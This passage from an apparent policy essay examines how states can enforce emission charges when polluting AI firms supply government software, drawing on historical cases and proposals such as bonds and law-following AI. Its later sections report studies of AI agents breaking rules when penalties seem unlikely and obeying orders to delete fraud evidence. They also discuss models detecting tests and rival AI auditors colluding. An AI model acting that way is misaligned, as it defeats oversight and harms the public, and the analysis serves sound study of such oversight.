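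The majority in Washington accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A supplier's update could change what the model does without the customer noticing, as with the audit software discussed earlier. Anthropic had also shown it was willing to refuse the Pentagon, although it did so openly during negotiations and not by secretly altering Claude.

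If a company's influence over its model is a good enough reason for an army to exclude that company, a tax office has at least as good a reason not to use a polluter's model on that polluter's own tax return. This reasoning applies to xAI as well as Anthropic, because every company that trains and updates a model has some influence over it.

Under the California ruling, courts can stop officials from using this power to exclude a company because they dislike its opinions. That limit would matter less in a dispute over an emission charge, because failing to pay a bill isn't speech. A company could still claim that the unpaid bill was a pretext for punishing its opinions.

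### Who holds the leverage

Anthropic and xAI both had models in military use during the same war, yet the government expelled Anthropic while trying to shield xAI from a lawsuit. Being useful to the military therefore isn't enough to protect a supplier. The two companies also wanted different things. Anthropic wanted to limit what the Pentagon could do, so the burden of agreeing would have fallen on the Pentagon. xAI wanted to keep its turbines running at Southaven, where much of the burden fell on people living nearby.

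An unpaid emission charge would be more like the turbines. It would harm the public, while the officials who used the company's AI might notice nothing wrong with the service.

The government's treatment of Anthropic may even have strengthened the remaining suppliers. After the government decided to remove Claude, it had fewer models to fall back on, and losing Grok as well would have been harder to manage. The June motion, which was meant to save one vendor from a shutdown, quotes a presidential memorandum on "dangerous dependencies on single vendors".

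Having several suppliers also helps less if they share equipment. In its October brief, xAI said that the Southaven facilities support Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini as well as Grok. If so, one disputed power plant serves models from three of the four companies that signed Pentagon contracts in July 2025, and the Pentagon could replace one company's model with another's and still depend on the same turbines. A shutdown would also affect Claude, which the Pentagon has told its staff to stop using.

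The courts acted independently, and against both the company and the government. Brown could decide the case without Grok, and the NAACP could sue without the EPA's permission, but neither could act quickly. The government has so far lost the main arguments before Brown, yet the company has still had most of the practical benefit that winning would have brought it.

An emission charge would avoid one difficulty in the case, because the company would have to pay money rather than shut down its turbines. Gas turbines emit very roughly half a tonne of carbon dioxide for each megawatt-hour of electricity. Running all year at 495 megawatts, the turbines in the complaint would emit about 2.2 million tonnes, and the company would owe about $87 million at $40 a tonne. A company that expects to lose billions without its turbines could pay that and keep Grok online, so the military would have little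 reason to object. But the government also opposed the fines that the NAACP asked for, which the company could have paid while keeping Grok online.

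## What happened when polluters or contractors controlled inspectors, police and tax collection

xAI did not employ the judge who heard the Southaven case or the officials who could have fined it. In some earlier cases, companies did pay the people who measured pollution, collected taxes or carried guns for the state. Most of these cases have nothing to do with an emission charge, but each involves a step that such a charge would need, and most of the states eventually got that step back.

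### Auditors whom the plants hired

The Indian state of Gujarat, where the Surat permit market later opened, has relied partly on private auditors to measure industrial pollution since 1996. The state's High Court created the system because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant likely to pollute heavily had to choose and pay its own auditor, who visited three times a year, took samples and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

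Audit prices suggested that many auditors weren't doing the work, even though the board could strike them off for a false report. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while taking and analysing the samples at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) concluded in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that auditors often skipped some measurements and presumably made up the numbers.

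The researchers ran a two-year experiment with the board at 473 plants, starting in 2009. About half the plants kept choosing their own auditors. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the other plants, paid that auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a common pool, and sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a fifth of the readings unannounced. In the second year they also paid accurate auditors more than inaccurate ones. Near the end they rechecked plants in both groups.

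| | Plants that chose their auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to rechecks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Share of excessive readings that auditors reported | about 35% | about 86% |

The last row can be calculated from the others if auditors never reported an excess that didn't exist. The old system did worse than average on dust from boilers. Auditors the plants had chosen reported only 7 percent of plants over the limit, while rechecks found 59 percent over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' dust readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

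Auditors like these report about one violation in eight. If an auditor checked the firm in the earlier tax example every year but exposed its unreported emissions only one time in eight, the firm would report no emissions and emit 76 tonnes instead of 60.

About six months after the last audit, the plants with assigned auditors also polluted less than the other plants, by 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to, puts the drop at 28 percent. Most of the drop was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, and the drop in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate shrinks by a third to a half if the few most extreme readings are given less weight.

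Honest readings had this effect because the board was already willing to punish the worst polluters. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. In the Surat monitoring trial described earlier, by contrast, better readings could not lead to a fine, and emissions stayed the same.

Gujarat recovered control of its audits without hiring its own auditors. The board's leaders approved the new rules in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that helped fund the study. Plants still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price, and software assigns the auditors at random. Duflo and colleagues introduced several changes together, so they can't tell which mattered most, though reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began. The state now also has to protect the assignment software, because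 anybody who could alter it could give a plant its preferred auditor again.

### Cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen used software in its cars to cheat on American emission tests, without controlling the people who ran them. From the 2009 model year, it sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with this software. The software could detect an official laboratory test because the test follows a published pattern of speeds. During a test, it ran the pollution controls fully. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

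The regulators' instruments accurately measured the car's emissions on the test bench, but the limit went unenforced on the road because nobody was measuring emissions there.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* reports that some of the company's cars were developing faults by 2012, and that engineers suspected running in test mode was straining the exhaust system. In 2014 the company changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when they detected a test, partly from the angle of the steering wheel. It also updated cars already on the road, telling regulators and customers that the update was meant to improve durability and emissions. A tax office that installs its supplier's updates similarly has to trust the supplier's description of what they do.

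Researchers outside the government made the discovery. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars around California with measuring equipment on board. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) found that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the nitrogen oxide limit and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third mostly stayed within it. When California's own laboratory tested the two cars that had exceeded the limit, both passed, emitting about half the limit or less.

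Thompson and colleagues did not name the manufacturers in their summary, and they warned against generalising from three cars. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the two high-emitting cars as Volkswagens. The study's finding gave regulators a discrepancy to explain, and for more than 18 months Volkswagen answered questions about it with data suggesting innocent mechanical faults.

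Volkswagen admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators demanded an explanation, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The regulators had made clear that they would not certify the company's 2016 diesels until it explained the readings. This was a strong threat, because no car can go on sale in the United States without a certificate from the EPA.

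In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion. With earlier settlements worth $15.7 billion, the total came to about $34,000 per car, though some of the money went to buying cars back and repairing environmental damage. The company also had to start testing its cars on the road with the kind of portable equipment that had exposed it.

The road tests succeeded because the software could not detect that a drive through Los Angeles was a test. The check on AI audit software described earlier, in which a tax office submits one plant's data under different owners' names, would fail if the software could distinguish those submissions from real tax returns.

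### Tax collectors who lent to the king

In seventeenth-century France, a tax farmer paid the crown for the right to collect a tax and kept whatever he collected above that price. The crown auctioned more than 40 of these rights, called farms, and the most important covered customs duties and sales taxes. The arrangement suited a king who knew little about what his subjects could pay. White (2004), in *From privatized to government‐administered tax collection*, attributes France's long use of tax farming partly to the difficulty of supervising collectors and partly to the crown's difficulty in borrowing cheaply.

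Borrowing made the crown dependent on tax farmers. They often handed over several years' receipts when they signed a lease, which amounted to a loan. At first the king had more power than the farmers, because he could cheat one and find another. The crown broke off more than a third of the leases it signed between 1598 and 1655. Antoine Feydeau, who ran two farms and had lent the crown a great deal, fled the country in 1626, and the king seized his property. Such treatment made the farms worth less as security for a loan, and credit became scarce.

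After 1661 a single group of financiers, the Company of General Farms, took over most of the tax farms. It was so large that the king could no longer cheat it without losing both his tax collector and one of his main lenders. Johnson argues in *The Cost of Credibility* that the company succeeded because the financiers could punish the king and therefore trust him. The real value of revenue from the farms rose fourfold by 1675 without a significant rise in trade or tax rates.

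A century later the same power hindered reform. The Company supplied about 40 percent of the crown's tax revenue in the mid-eighteenth century, and it paid many royal debts with its own short-term notes. It customarily gave the finance minister a large bribe, typically 300,000 livres, when he signed a new lease. Its members also sold shares in their seats to people at court, and Louis XV owned one.

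The Company kept the surplus from the taxes it collected, so it had a strong incentive to collect them from the public. But the crown couldn't enforce its own claims against the Company, such as a right to audit it or to demand better terms. Members earned an average return of 19 percent on their leases and as much as 37 percent in some years. An AI company that ran a tax office's audits would have a similar mix of motives, since it would gain nothing by being lenient with other taxpayers.

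Several finance ministers tried to regain control. Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot refused the bribe and began auditing the Company, and its members helped get him removed in 1776. In October 1783 Henri d'Ormesson cancelled its lease. Holders of 30 million livres of its notes demanded payment, the Company refused, and 30 of its members warned Louis XVI what a default would do to his finances. Within a week the king dismissed d'Ormesson and restored the lease.

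This is the clearest historical example of the earlier condition for a credible threat, *B* > *q* × *L*. The Company was almost certain to retaliate, so *q* was close to one, and the king had no other lender ready, so *L* was very large.

Jacques Necker had done better in 1780, when he took some taxes away from the Company and bought out 20 of its 60 members for 1.56 million livres each. He raised the money by selling the right to manage the taxes he had removed, and made a profit for the crown. Nobody lost an investment, so the Company didn't resist. But private agents still collected the taxes, and Necker had to accept a law that reserved future seats for the sons of existing members.

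France regained control of tax collection only through revolution. In 1788 the crown, unable to pay its debts or reform its taxes, summoned the Estates General, an assembly that had not met since 1614. The revolutionaries abolished the General Farm in 1791. In May 1794 they guillotined 28 of its former members, including the chemist Antoine Lavoisier.

England had ended the same dependence on tax collectors more easily. The crown took over customs collection in 1671 and the excise, a tax on goods such as beer, in 1683. Soon afterwards, Parliament's backing and the new Bank of England gave the government another way to borrow, so it no longer needed rich tax collectors to lend it money. Johnson reports that Britain raised 22 percent of national income in tax by the end of the eighteenth century, up from 17 percent at the start, while the French share had fallen.

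### Police on the coal companies' payroll

In 1865 Pennsylvania allowed railway companies to employ their own police, and a year later it extended this right to the owners of coal mines, furnaces and rolling mills. The companies chose and paid the men, known as the Coal and Iron Police, and the governor commissioned each one with the powers of a Philadelphia policeman. By 1900 there were about 5,000 of them. A local history, *Coal and Iron Police*, recounts that companies hired them to protect property but also used them to break strikes and evict miners' families. When the police themselves broke the criminal law, it often went unenforced.

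The killing of the miner John Barkoski in February 1929 brought the system close to its end. Two of the Pittsburgh Coal Company's police officers arrested him and took him to their barracks, and he left hours later with a collapsed lung and died. The state put three officers on trial. The company's own doctor testified that he had seen their lieutenant beating Barkoski as he lay half-conscious, and a former company policeman described further beatings with a poker and a strap. The defence claimed that Barkoski had stabbed an officer and was injured in the struggle.

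The jury acquitted all three, and the judge agreed with the district attorney that the jurors had been incompetent. Butler (1929), who firmly opposed the company police, covered the case and the later attempt at reform for *The Nation* in *Coal and Iron Justice*. The legislature passed two bills, one that would have confined the police mostly to company property and another that changed little except their name. Governor John Fisher signed the second.

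The governor had never lost the legal power to end the system. In *Coal & Iron Police* (1926), Pennsylvania's attorney general, Woodruff, advised that the 1866 law let a governor refuse any commission and revoke any or all of them at any time. He thought legislators had included this power because they foresaw that police chosen and paid by coal companies might oppress other people.

In the early decades, a governor who used that power would have had no state police to send in place of the company police. Pennsylvania created a state force in 1905, after national outrage over the company police, but ExplorePAHistory's *Pennsylvania State Police, circa 1910* notes that the new force was meant to supplement them. From then on, the main obstacle was that governors and legislators were unwilling to confront the coal industry.

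Gifford Pinchot, who began a second term as governor in 1931, revoked every company police commission that summer. Companies could keep guards on their own property, but the state police would deal with strikes, according to a wire report from that June, *Pinchot Rescinds Mine Police Order*. An executive order could easily end the 65-year-old system because the company police had only the authority the state granted them, and the state by then had people who could do the work.

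### Soldiers at the Grasberg mine

The American company Freeport-McMoRan, which runs the Grasberg copper and gold mine in the Indonesian region of Papua, paid part of the cost of the state soldiers and police who guarded it. It disclosed spending $4.7 million on this support in 2001 and $5.6 million in 2002. In December 2005 *The New York Times* reported, from company records, that Freeport had given officers and their units nearly $20 million between 1998 and 2004, some of it directly to individual commanders. Freeport replied that it needed the protection and that the government could not provide enough food, housing and transport in such a remote place.

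Over the same years the mine discharged its tailings, the ground-up rock left over from extracting the metal, into a river system that runs to the sea. Norway's Council on Ethics, which advises the country's state pension fund, put the amount at about 230,000 tonnes a day in 2006, and the fund sold its shares in the company. Indonesian environment officials complained repeatedly that the discharge broke water pollution rules. Freeport maintained that the government had approved its waste plan.

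Indonesia's environment ministry lost the argument over Freeport's discharge within the government, before enforcement depended on soldiers or police. The mine was one of the country's largest taxpayers, which gave other ministries a reason to leave it alone. Freeport also paid soldiers, but the public record doesn't show a soldier or policeman refusing an order to stop the discharge. The payments would have mattered more if the government had tried to shut the mine, because it would have had to rely on officers who were receiving money from the company.

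In 2018 a state-owned company paid about $3.9 billion to raise Indonesia's stake in the mine's operating company to 51 percent. The state gained much more control over the business, but the mine kept putting tailings into the river. As majority owner, the state now had more to lose from a rule that would make the mine expensive to run.

### A company with an army of its own

The East India Company, a trading business based in London, went further than any of these firms. By the early nineteenth century it had more than 150,000 soldiers in India, where it also collected taxes and ran courts. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) compares the power of today's technology companies with the Company's, but notes that they may lack its economic and military strength.

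Two states tried to make the Company obey them, and only one succeeded. In Bengal, the Company's employees traded on their own account and used its privileges to avoid customs duties. The ruler, Mir Qasim, could not make them pay, so in 1763 he abolished the duties for everybody to let Indian merchants at least compete on equal terms. The Company went to war with him and won.

The Mughal emperor, Mir Qasim's nominal overlord, had joined the losing side. In 1765 he granted the Company the right to collect the revenue of Bengal and its neighbouring provinces in return for 2.6 million rupees a year. This was a form of tax farming, but the Company had a stronger army than the emperor. Within a decade it had stopped paying, and he could not make it pay.

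The British Parliament took 85 years to gain control of the East India Company. In 1772 the Company ran out of money and asked the government for help. The following year Parliament lent it £1.4 million and limited its dividends until it repaid the loan. Parliament also passed a law that barred the Company's officials in India from accepting gifts and required its directors to show ministers their correspondence about revenue and war. An act of 1784 created a board of ministers who could give the directors orders on those subjects. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and made it stop trading altogether from 1834.

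In 1857 most of the Indian regiments in the Company's Bengal army rebelled or broke up. The British government sent troops to help defeat the rebellion, and in 1858 Parliament transferred the Company's territories, revenues and armies to the Crown.

Parliament could do all this because the Company depended on Britain for things it could not seize in India. Its privileges came from a charter that Parliament had to renew, usually every 20 years, and Parliament could impose new conditions each time. Its directors, shareholders and warehouses were in London, within reach of British courts. The Royal Navy could cut the sea route between the Company and its most important market. Some British army regiments were serving in India by then, alongside the Company's troops.

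Britain could also enforce its laws without the East India Company, whose army was months away by sea and whose clerks didn't run the British tax office. The Mughal emperor lacked this independence, because the Company collected his revenue and controlled the strongest army in the region.

The British government depended on the Company in other ways, which helps explain why reform was so slow. In 1767 the Company promised to pay the Treasury £400,000 a year, and many members of Parliament owned its shares. In 1783 the House of Lords rejected a bill to put the Company's affairs under commissioners chosen by Parliament, after George III let it be known that he would consider the bill's supporters enemies. The Crown finally took over only after a rebellion and a brutal war. This restored control to London, but the people of India still had no say over the officials who governed them.

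Thomas Hobbes had warned a century before these events that great corporations could live inside a state like "worms in the entrails of a natural man". *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025) quotes him and argues that today's technology billionaires differ from the old colonial companies because they have no armies and use the state's power instead. A company without soldiers should be easier to coerce than the East India Company was. But if its systems run the tax office, the government lacks what Parliament had, an administration that could function without the firm it was trying to control.

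### People who could refuse

In all these cases except Volkswagen's, the company relied mainly on people, who can change sides. In the second year of the Gujarat experiment, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked for both groups of plants. These firms reported higher pollution at the plants that had not chosen them. The existing auditors responded to the new terms, so the board did not need to find more honest ones.

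Others broke with their employers at some risk to themselves. A doctor employed by the coal company testified against the officers who beat John Barkoski. According to the statement of facts in Volkswagen's plea agreement, an employee disobeyed his supervisors in August 2015 by telling California's regulators that the cars treated their exhaust differently during tests.

Soldiers have refused on a larger scale. Men of the French Guards, a royal regiment, joined the crowd that stormed the Bastille in July 1789. The East India Company lost its territories after its soldiers mutinied. The Crown took over the Company's European troops without asking them to enlist again. So many protested that the government offered them a discharge, and about 10,000 accepted.

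These examples should reassure a tax office only a little. The French Guards were disobeying the state, so refusing orders doesn't always help the law. Refusal can also come very late. Volkswagen's software was on the road for about six years before the employee spoke up, and he did so only when regulators were already close to discovering it. In Pennsylvania, the testimony of a doctor and a former policeman did not persuade the jury.

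Even so, a company that needs many people to keep a secret risks exposure, and it can reduce that risk by replacing some of them with software. Suppose that 50 people know about a fraud, and that each has a 2 percent chance of exposing it in any year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64 percent. If software replaces all but five of them, the chance falls to about 10 percent. The long silence at Volkswagen suggests that people in the same company don't decide independently, so the real figures could be much lower, but having fewer witnesses still makes exposure less likely.

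A government also has nothing to offer an AI system to win it over, whereas it could pay Gujarat's auditors for accuracy or hire a company policeman into the state force. If the supplier controls the model, it can change how every copy behaves with one update, a degree of control the East India Company did not have over its regiments in 1857.

When cheating involves software, investigators can keep a copy of the software and run it again. They could retest a Volkswagen as often as they liked, but nobody could rerun an auditor's visit to a factory. A tax office with its own copy of an AI model could give it the same return a thousand times with small changes. If the model runs only on the supplier's computers, the office can still send it test cases, but it can't be sure that the same model will be there the next day.

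A developer could train a model to refuse illegal orders, as a conscientious inspector might. But the model would learn what counts as illegal from the developer, which may itself owe the emission charge.

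## Ways to make an emission charge bind without relying on the polluter's AI

A state that can't be sure whose interests its AI serves can rely on it less. It can collect the charge before the firm pollutes, or collect it from the firm's fuel supplier. It can also keep enough instruments, staff and models of its own to bill the firm without the AI supplier's help. The state must still be able to use force to carry out any of these measures, though often against a company with less power to resist than an AI supplier.

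### Taking the money first

Assurance bonds, such as the deposits in Surat, give the state the money before a firm breaks the rule. *Environmental Bonds and Environmental Research in Innovative Activities* (Perrings, 1989) considers bonds for activities without precedent, whose dangers nobody has a strong private reason to investigate. In *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*, Costanza and Perrings turned the idea into a general scheme in which a firm would deposit an amount equal to the best current estimate of the worst damage it might do. The firm would get the money back, with part of the interest, once it showed that the damage had not happened.

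That last condition could help a state with weak enforcers. A firm that owes an ordinary tax keeps the money if an official loses his nerve or the audit system stops working. If the firm has posted a bond instead, the money stays on deposit during any delay, and the firm needs a working court to get it back.

Suppose a firm saves $40 million a year by not paying its emission charge, and the state has an 80 percent chance of finding out after three years. By then the firm has saved $120 million. To deter the firm, the bond must be at least $120 million ÷ 0.8, or $150 million, ignoring interest. The required bond grows quickly if the state takes longer to find out or is less likely to.

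| Chance of discovery | Bond needed if discovery takes 3 years | Bond needed if discovery takes 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $150 million | $300 million |
| 40% | $300 million | $600 million |
| 10% | $1.2 billion | $2.4 billion |

A bond therefore protects collection and seizure but not measurement. If the firm supplies the audit software and its chance of being caught falls to 10 percent, a $150 million bond costs it $15 million on average, far less than the $120 million it saves. Requiring the firm to prove its good conduct helps only if the proof comes from a source the firm doesn't control.

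American coal mining has a long record of bonds that were too small. Federal law requires coal companies to guarantee that they will restore the land they mine. GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018) found that regulators held about $10.2 billion in guarantees in 2017. Most were surety bonds, in which another company promises to pay. But according to Courthouse News, $1.2 billion were self-bonds, which rest only on the coal company's own finances. Insurance Journal (2016) quoted the head of the federal mining regulator as saying of self-bonds, "There is no money behind that promise." Three of the four largest American coal companies had filed for bankruptcy within the previous year. Earth Track calculated in *Self-Bonding in an Era of Coal Bankruptcy* that bankrupt companies held $2.4 billion of the $3.86 billion in self-bonds then outstanding.

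GAO recommended that Congress abolish self-bonds, but Congress had not done so by February 2026. Regulators also struggle to get more money for unforeseen costs, such as treating polluted water for many years. Savage (2022) told a House subcommittee that regulators were reluctant to use all their powers because doing so might push coal companies into insolvency. An AI supplier could similarly warn that a larger bond would interrupt its service to the state.

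Even so, the economist James Boyd reviewed American rules and concluded that requiring such guarantees significantly improves deterrence and cost recovery. A bond for an emission charge should also be easier to set than one for a mine, because the state can multiply expected emissions by the tax rate. At $40 a tonne, the owner of the turbines in the Southaven lawsuit would owe about $87 million a year. With the same three-year delay and 80 percent chance of discovery, the owner would need a bond of about $326 million.

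Who holds the bond matters as much as its size. A firm could take back its bond if it controlled the holder's payment system, or if the holder feared losing the firm's services. A central bank that keeps its own records and runs its own software would be safer than a commercial bank on the firm's cloud. The firm may also worry that the government could confiscate the deposit, as French kings did with their tax farmers' property. A holder in another country might reassure both sides, though the state would then depend on that country's courts.

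A surety company would let the firm tie up less cash and would have its own reason to watch the firm. But regulators told GAO they sometimes found it hard to judge whether a surety company was sound. Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent, since according to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), it does not seem to have improved customers' security much.

The state still needs force to make the firm pay the deposit. The best time to collect it is before a plant opens, when the firm needs a gas connection and the state may not yet depend on the firm's AI. If the firm starts its turbines without paying, someone must be able to shut off the gas.

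### Charging the fuel supplier

A state can charge for carbon dioxide without measuring anything at the chimney, because the carbon in the fuel determines how much the plant emits. Natural gas is commonly sold by the million British thermal units, and burning that much releases about 53 kilograms of carbon dioxide. At $40 a tonne, the charge is $2.12. The gas supplier pays it to the state and adds it to the customer's bill. The state has few suppliers to watch. Gilbert Metcalf and David Weisbach estimated in 2009 that a carbon tax could cover about 80 percent of U.S. emissions by collecting from a few thousand taxpayers.

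The charge then falls on the gas supplier, which the tax office can more easily confront. If the AI company refuses to pay its gas bill, the supplier has its own reason to cut off the gas. The state must still be able to seize the supplier's assets, but doing so does not put the tax office's software at risk.

An AI company could avoid this by buying gas wells and a pipeline, which would make it the fuel supplier. It might also supply the gas company's metering software. The tax office could get a second figure from a mechanical meter or from the records of the pipeline company that delivered the gas.

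The method works much less well for other pollutants. How much nitrogen oxide and formaldehyde the Southaven turbines emit depends on how the gas burns and what equipment cleans the exhaust. A charge on gas would give the owner no reason to install that equipment, so the neighbours would still need someone to measure what leaves the chimney.

A state could also collect the charge when a company buys its AI chips. These are easy to detect and count, and they come from few makers, as O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues note in *Law-Following AI* (2025). If a chip and its cooling use one kilowatt all year, and the power comes from gas turbines, they cause about 4.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Five years of the charge would come to about $880, a small part of the price of a leading AI chip. Customs officers could collect this at the border and would need force mainly against smugglers.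 But a company that planned to use solar power would pay the same amount, and the charge would give a company using gas no reason to switch after paying. Refunds for clean power would fix this, but the state would have to check where the power came from.

### Metering tokens

In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez propose taxing tokens, the pieces of text that AI models read and write. The AI company would pay a percentage of what it bills users. Each country would tax the tokens used there, wherever the data centre was. The tax would apply only to sales to final customers, not to AI services that one business sells to another.

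The cloud company that runs the model would count the tokens and report the tax due, using a three-stage audit. It would first try to verify the count from the model's inputs and outputs alone. If that failed, it would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. As a last resort, the AI company would have to reveal how the model had generated its text.

Irwin, Wu and Barez acknowledge that only the last stage would work today. An AI company can split the same text into different numbers of tokens, secretly run a cheaper model, or hide the tokens a model uses for reasoning. A business that runs an open model on its own computers has no cloud company to report it, so Irwin, Wu and Barez suggest an international register of advanced chips.

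Their audit also assumes that the cloud company is independent. When the cloud company also makes the model, they would give the combined company the same duties, so it would audit its own tax. In Gujarat, plants only chose their auditors, and even then the auditors reported falsely low readings. A state would need an outside auditor for such companies, and the power to fine any company that refused to open its records.

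Even an honest count of tokens would be a poor measure of pollution, because a token from a solar-powered data centre counts the same as one from a gas-fired one. Irwin, Wu and Barez also consider taxing floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. They object that a company that halved the calculations behind each answer would halve its tax while replacing just as much human work. That is a drawback in a tax meant to make up for lost wage taxes, but it would be an advantage in an emission charge, since fewer calculations usually mean less electricity.

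The standard amount is more useful for pollution. A state could assume that a plant runs at full power all year and charge for every tonne, unless the owner proves that it ran less. At Southaven the bill would start at $87 million, and an owner who had run the turbines half the time could halve it by producing gas bills. The assumption has to be high, because a firm that pollutes more than average would accept a charge based on the average. The state would have much less to measure, but it would still have to collect the money.

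### Several suppliers, and what holds them together

A tax office can protect its assessments by checking each return with software from rival companies. If three systems each miss 40 percent of hidden emissions and fail independently, only 6.4 percent will get past all three. The second and third checks may add little if all three systems are versions of the same model, because they could miss the same emissions.

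Two companies that audit each other may also go easy on each other. Suppose this saves each of them $40 million a year. A company that exposed its rival could lose its own $40 million in every later year, which is worth $360 million today if a dollar next year is worth 90 cents now. Few government software contracts would bring in that much profit.

The state can make collusion harder by assigning auditors at random, as Gujarat now does, and keeping their names secret so that a company doesn't know whom to punish. If there are only two possible auditors, though, the company could easily guess. It would be better to include a supplier that owns no power plants or large generators and so has no emission bill of its own to protect. That supplier could still be bribed or bought, so the state would need some power to block a takeover by a polluter. Extra systems also cost money, and they protect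 only the measurement of emissions and the assessment of the bill, not its collection.

### Public computers and people who can do the work

A government could run its own AI on its own machines. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model trained on a public supercomputer, along with its training data and code. Apertus was much weaker than the leading commercial models, but calculating an emission bill takes little more than multiplying tonnes by a rate. A public model could protect the assessment of charges and help a court sort evidence, though the government would still buy chips from a private company.

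The usual objection to a public backup system is its cost. If a firm ten thousand times larger than the supplier in the earlier example also escaped nine-tenths of its audits, it would underpay the state by about $16 million a year. A backup system that cost $2 million a year would pay for itself by recovering an eighth of that shortfall. A small country with few large polluters might not recover enough, but several countries could share one system.

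Human staff are a simpler backup, and collecting the charge from fuel suppliers makes them affordable because fewer companies need auditing. If 3,000 companies owed the charge and one auditor could check 30 a year, 100 auditors could check them all. The auditors could practise each year by calculating the largest bills by hand, without the polluters' AI. Those bills would be of little use in a dispute unless courts accepted them as evidence.

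O'Keefe and colleagues also value human staff as a safeguard against coups, but they doubt that governments should do without AI, because it could improve public services, foreign rivals will use it, and people may eventually need trusted AI systems to supervise untrusted ones. Keeping people in reserve avoids most of the drawbacks of doing without AI, but a finance minister looking for savings will be tempted to cut 100 auditors whose work a machine can do. Staff can also take money from a polluter, as soldiers did at the Grasberg mine.

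### AI that refuses illegal orders

A public model frees the tax office from its supplier, but the model still obeys whoever gives it orders, including a minister who wants to help a friendly company. O'Keefe and colleagues propose "law-following" AI, which works loyally for its user but refuses to break the law. They think governments need it most, because an AI system that breaks the law doesn't face prison or a lawsuit as a human official might. They would allow an AI agent into sensitive government jobs only after it had passed a test of whether it obeys the law.

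Such a system could protect measurement, assessment and judgment by refusing to falsify a reading or a bill, whether a minister or its maker asked it to. Inside a polluting company, it would refuse to file a false return, which would leave the state with less to enforce. The state would still need bailiffs to collect from a company that ignored its bill.

Current models follow the law unevenly. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) asked twelve models to recommend a supplier of printer toner. A state environmental rule required certified suppliers. The cheapest of these charged $5,200, and an uncertified one charged $2,800. Ten of the models complied every time when the instructions stated the requirement and mentioned no fine. Only five still did when the instructions added that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Under those instructions, Google's Gemini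 3 Flash complied 34 percent of the time.

The calculation matches Gary Becker's economic model of crime, since an unlikely $2,400 fine costs less on average than the $2,400 saved. An emission charge can work on companies whose AI reasons this way if the expected penalty is high enough, but a tax office can't safely use a model that reasons this way about its own duties. Across all the tests, compliance ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 percent by model, and standard safety benchmarks did not predict which models would comply. The rule appeared in the models' written reasoning in 96 percent of more than 6,000 violations, so an auditor with access to that reasoning could have found most of them.

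Better training can make a large difference, at least for serious crimes. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested 16 models in a fictional company whose chief executive orders an AI agent to delete evidence of fraud and violence. Twelve models obeyed in at least half of their ten runs, and four never obeyed. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 obeyed every time, while its newer GPT-5.2 always refused and tried to get help for the victim.

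It may be harder to teach AI to follow mundane rules. *ScrapeBench* (2026) tested whether AI agents respect websites' bans on automated copying, and found that they did so less than 5 percent of the time when their instructions were neutral. The two experiments used different models and methods, so their results can't be compared directly. But the rules for an emission return are more like a website's terms than like a law against violent crime.

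*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) criticises the proposal for treating AI models too much like ordinary software, whose behaviour a programmer can set with rules. A government can only test how a trained model behaves in a sample of cases, and a model that detects the test may behave better than usual, as Volkswagen's cars did. If the supplier runs the test, the government must again trust the supplier. If a government laboratory runs it, the laboratory needs experts, secret test cases and its own copy of the model. It might also need help from AI, preferably from a company that owes no emission charge.

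A tax office is usually free to choose which firms to audit, so a model that never selected its maker's plants might not break any law. Legislators could close this gap by requiring an audit of every large polluter at fixed intervals, which would make skipping one illegal. The model would still have to decide what a disputed law means. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having it predict how a court would rule, but many government decisions never reach a court. They also worry that one judge's ruling could change the behaviour of every law-following system at once, and suggest giving such cases to a panel of randomly chosen judges.

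### Checking reports against the air

A measurement taken without the firm's equipment can expose a false report even when everyone in the tax office believes the report. German scientists recently checked emissions of sulphur hexafluoride this way. The gas is used to insulate electrical equipment, and over a century a tonne of it warms the planet as much as 24,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

Germany bases its official figures for SF6 emissions on sales, assumed leakage rates and information that companies volunteer. For 2022 it attributed 68 percent of the emissions to people throwing away old soundproof windows. Those windows are spread around the country, so the emissions should have been too. In *Characterization of German SF6 Emissions*, Meixner, Wagenhäuser and colleagues used readings from 22 European air stations to locate the sources. A weather model traced the air at each station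 backwards for up to 30 days. A second model then adjusted the emissions assumed for each area until they matched the readings. About a third of Germany's emissions came from one area in the south.

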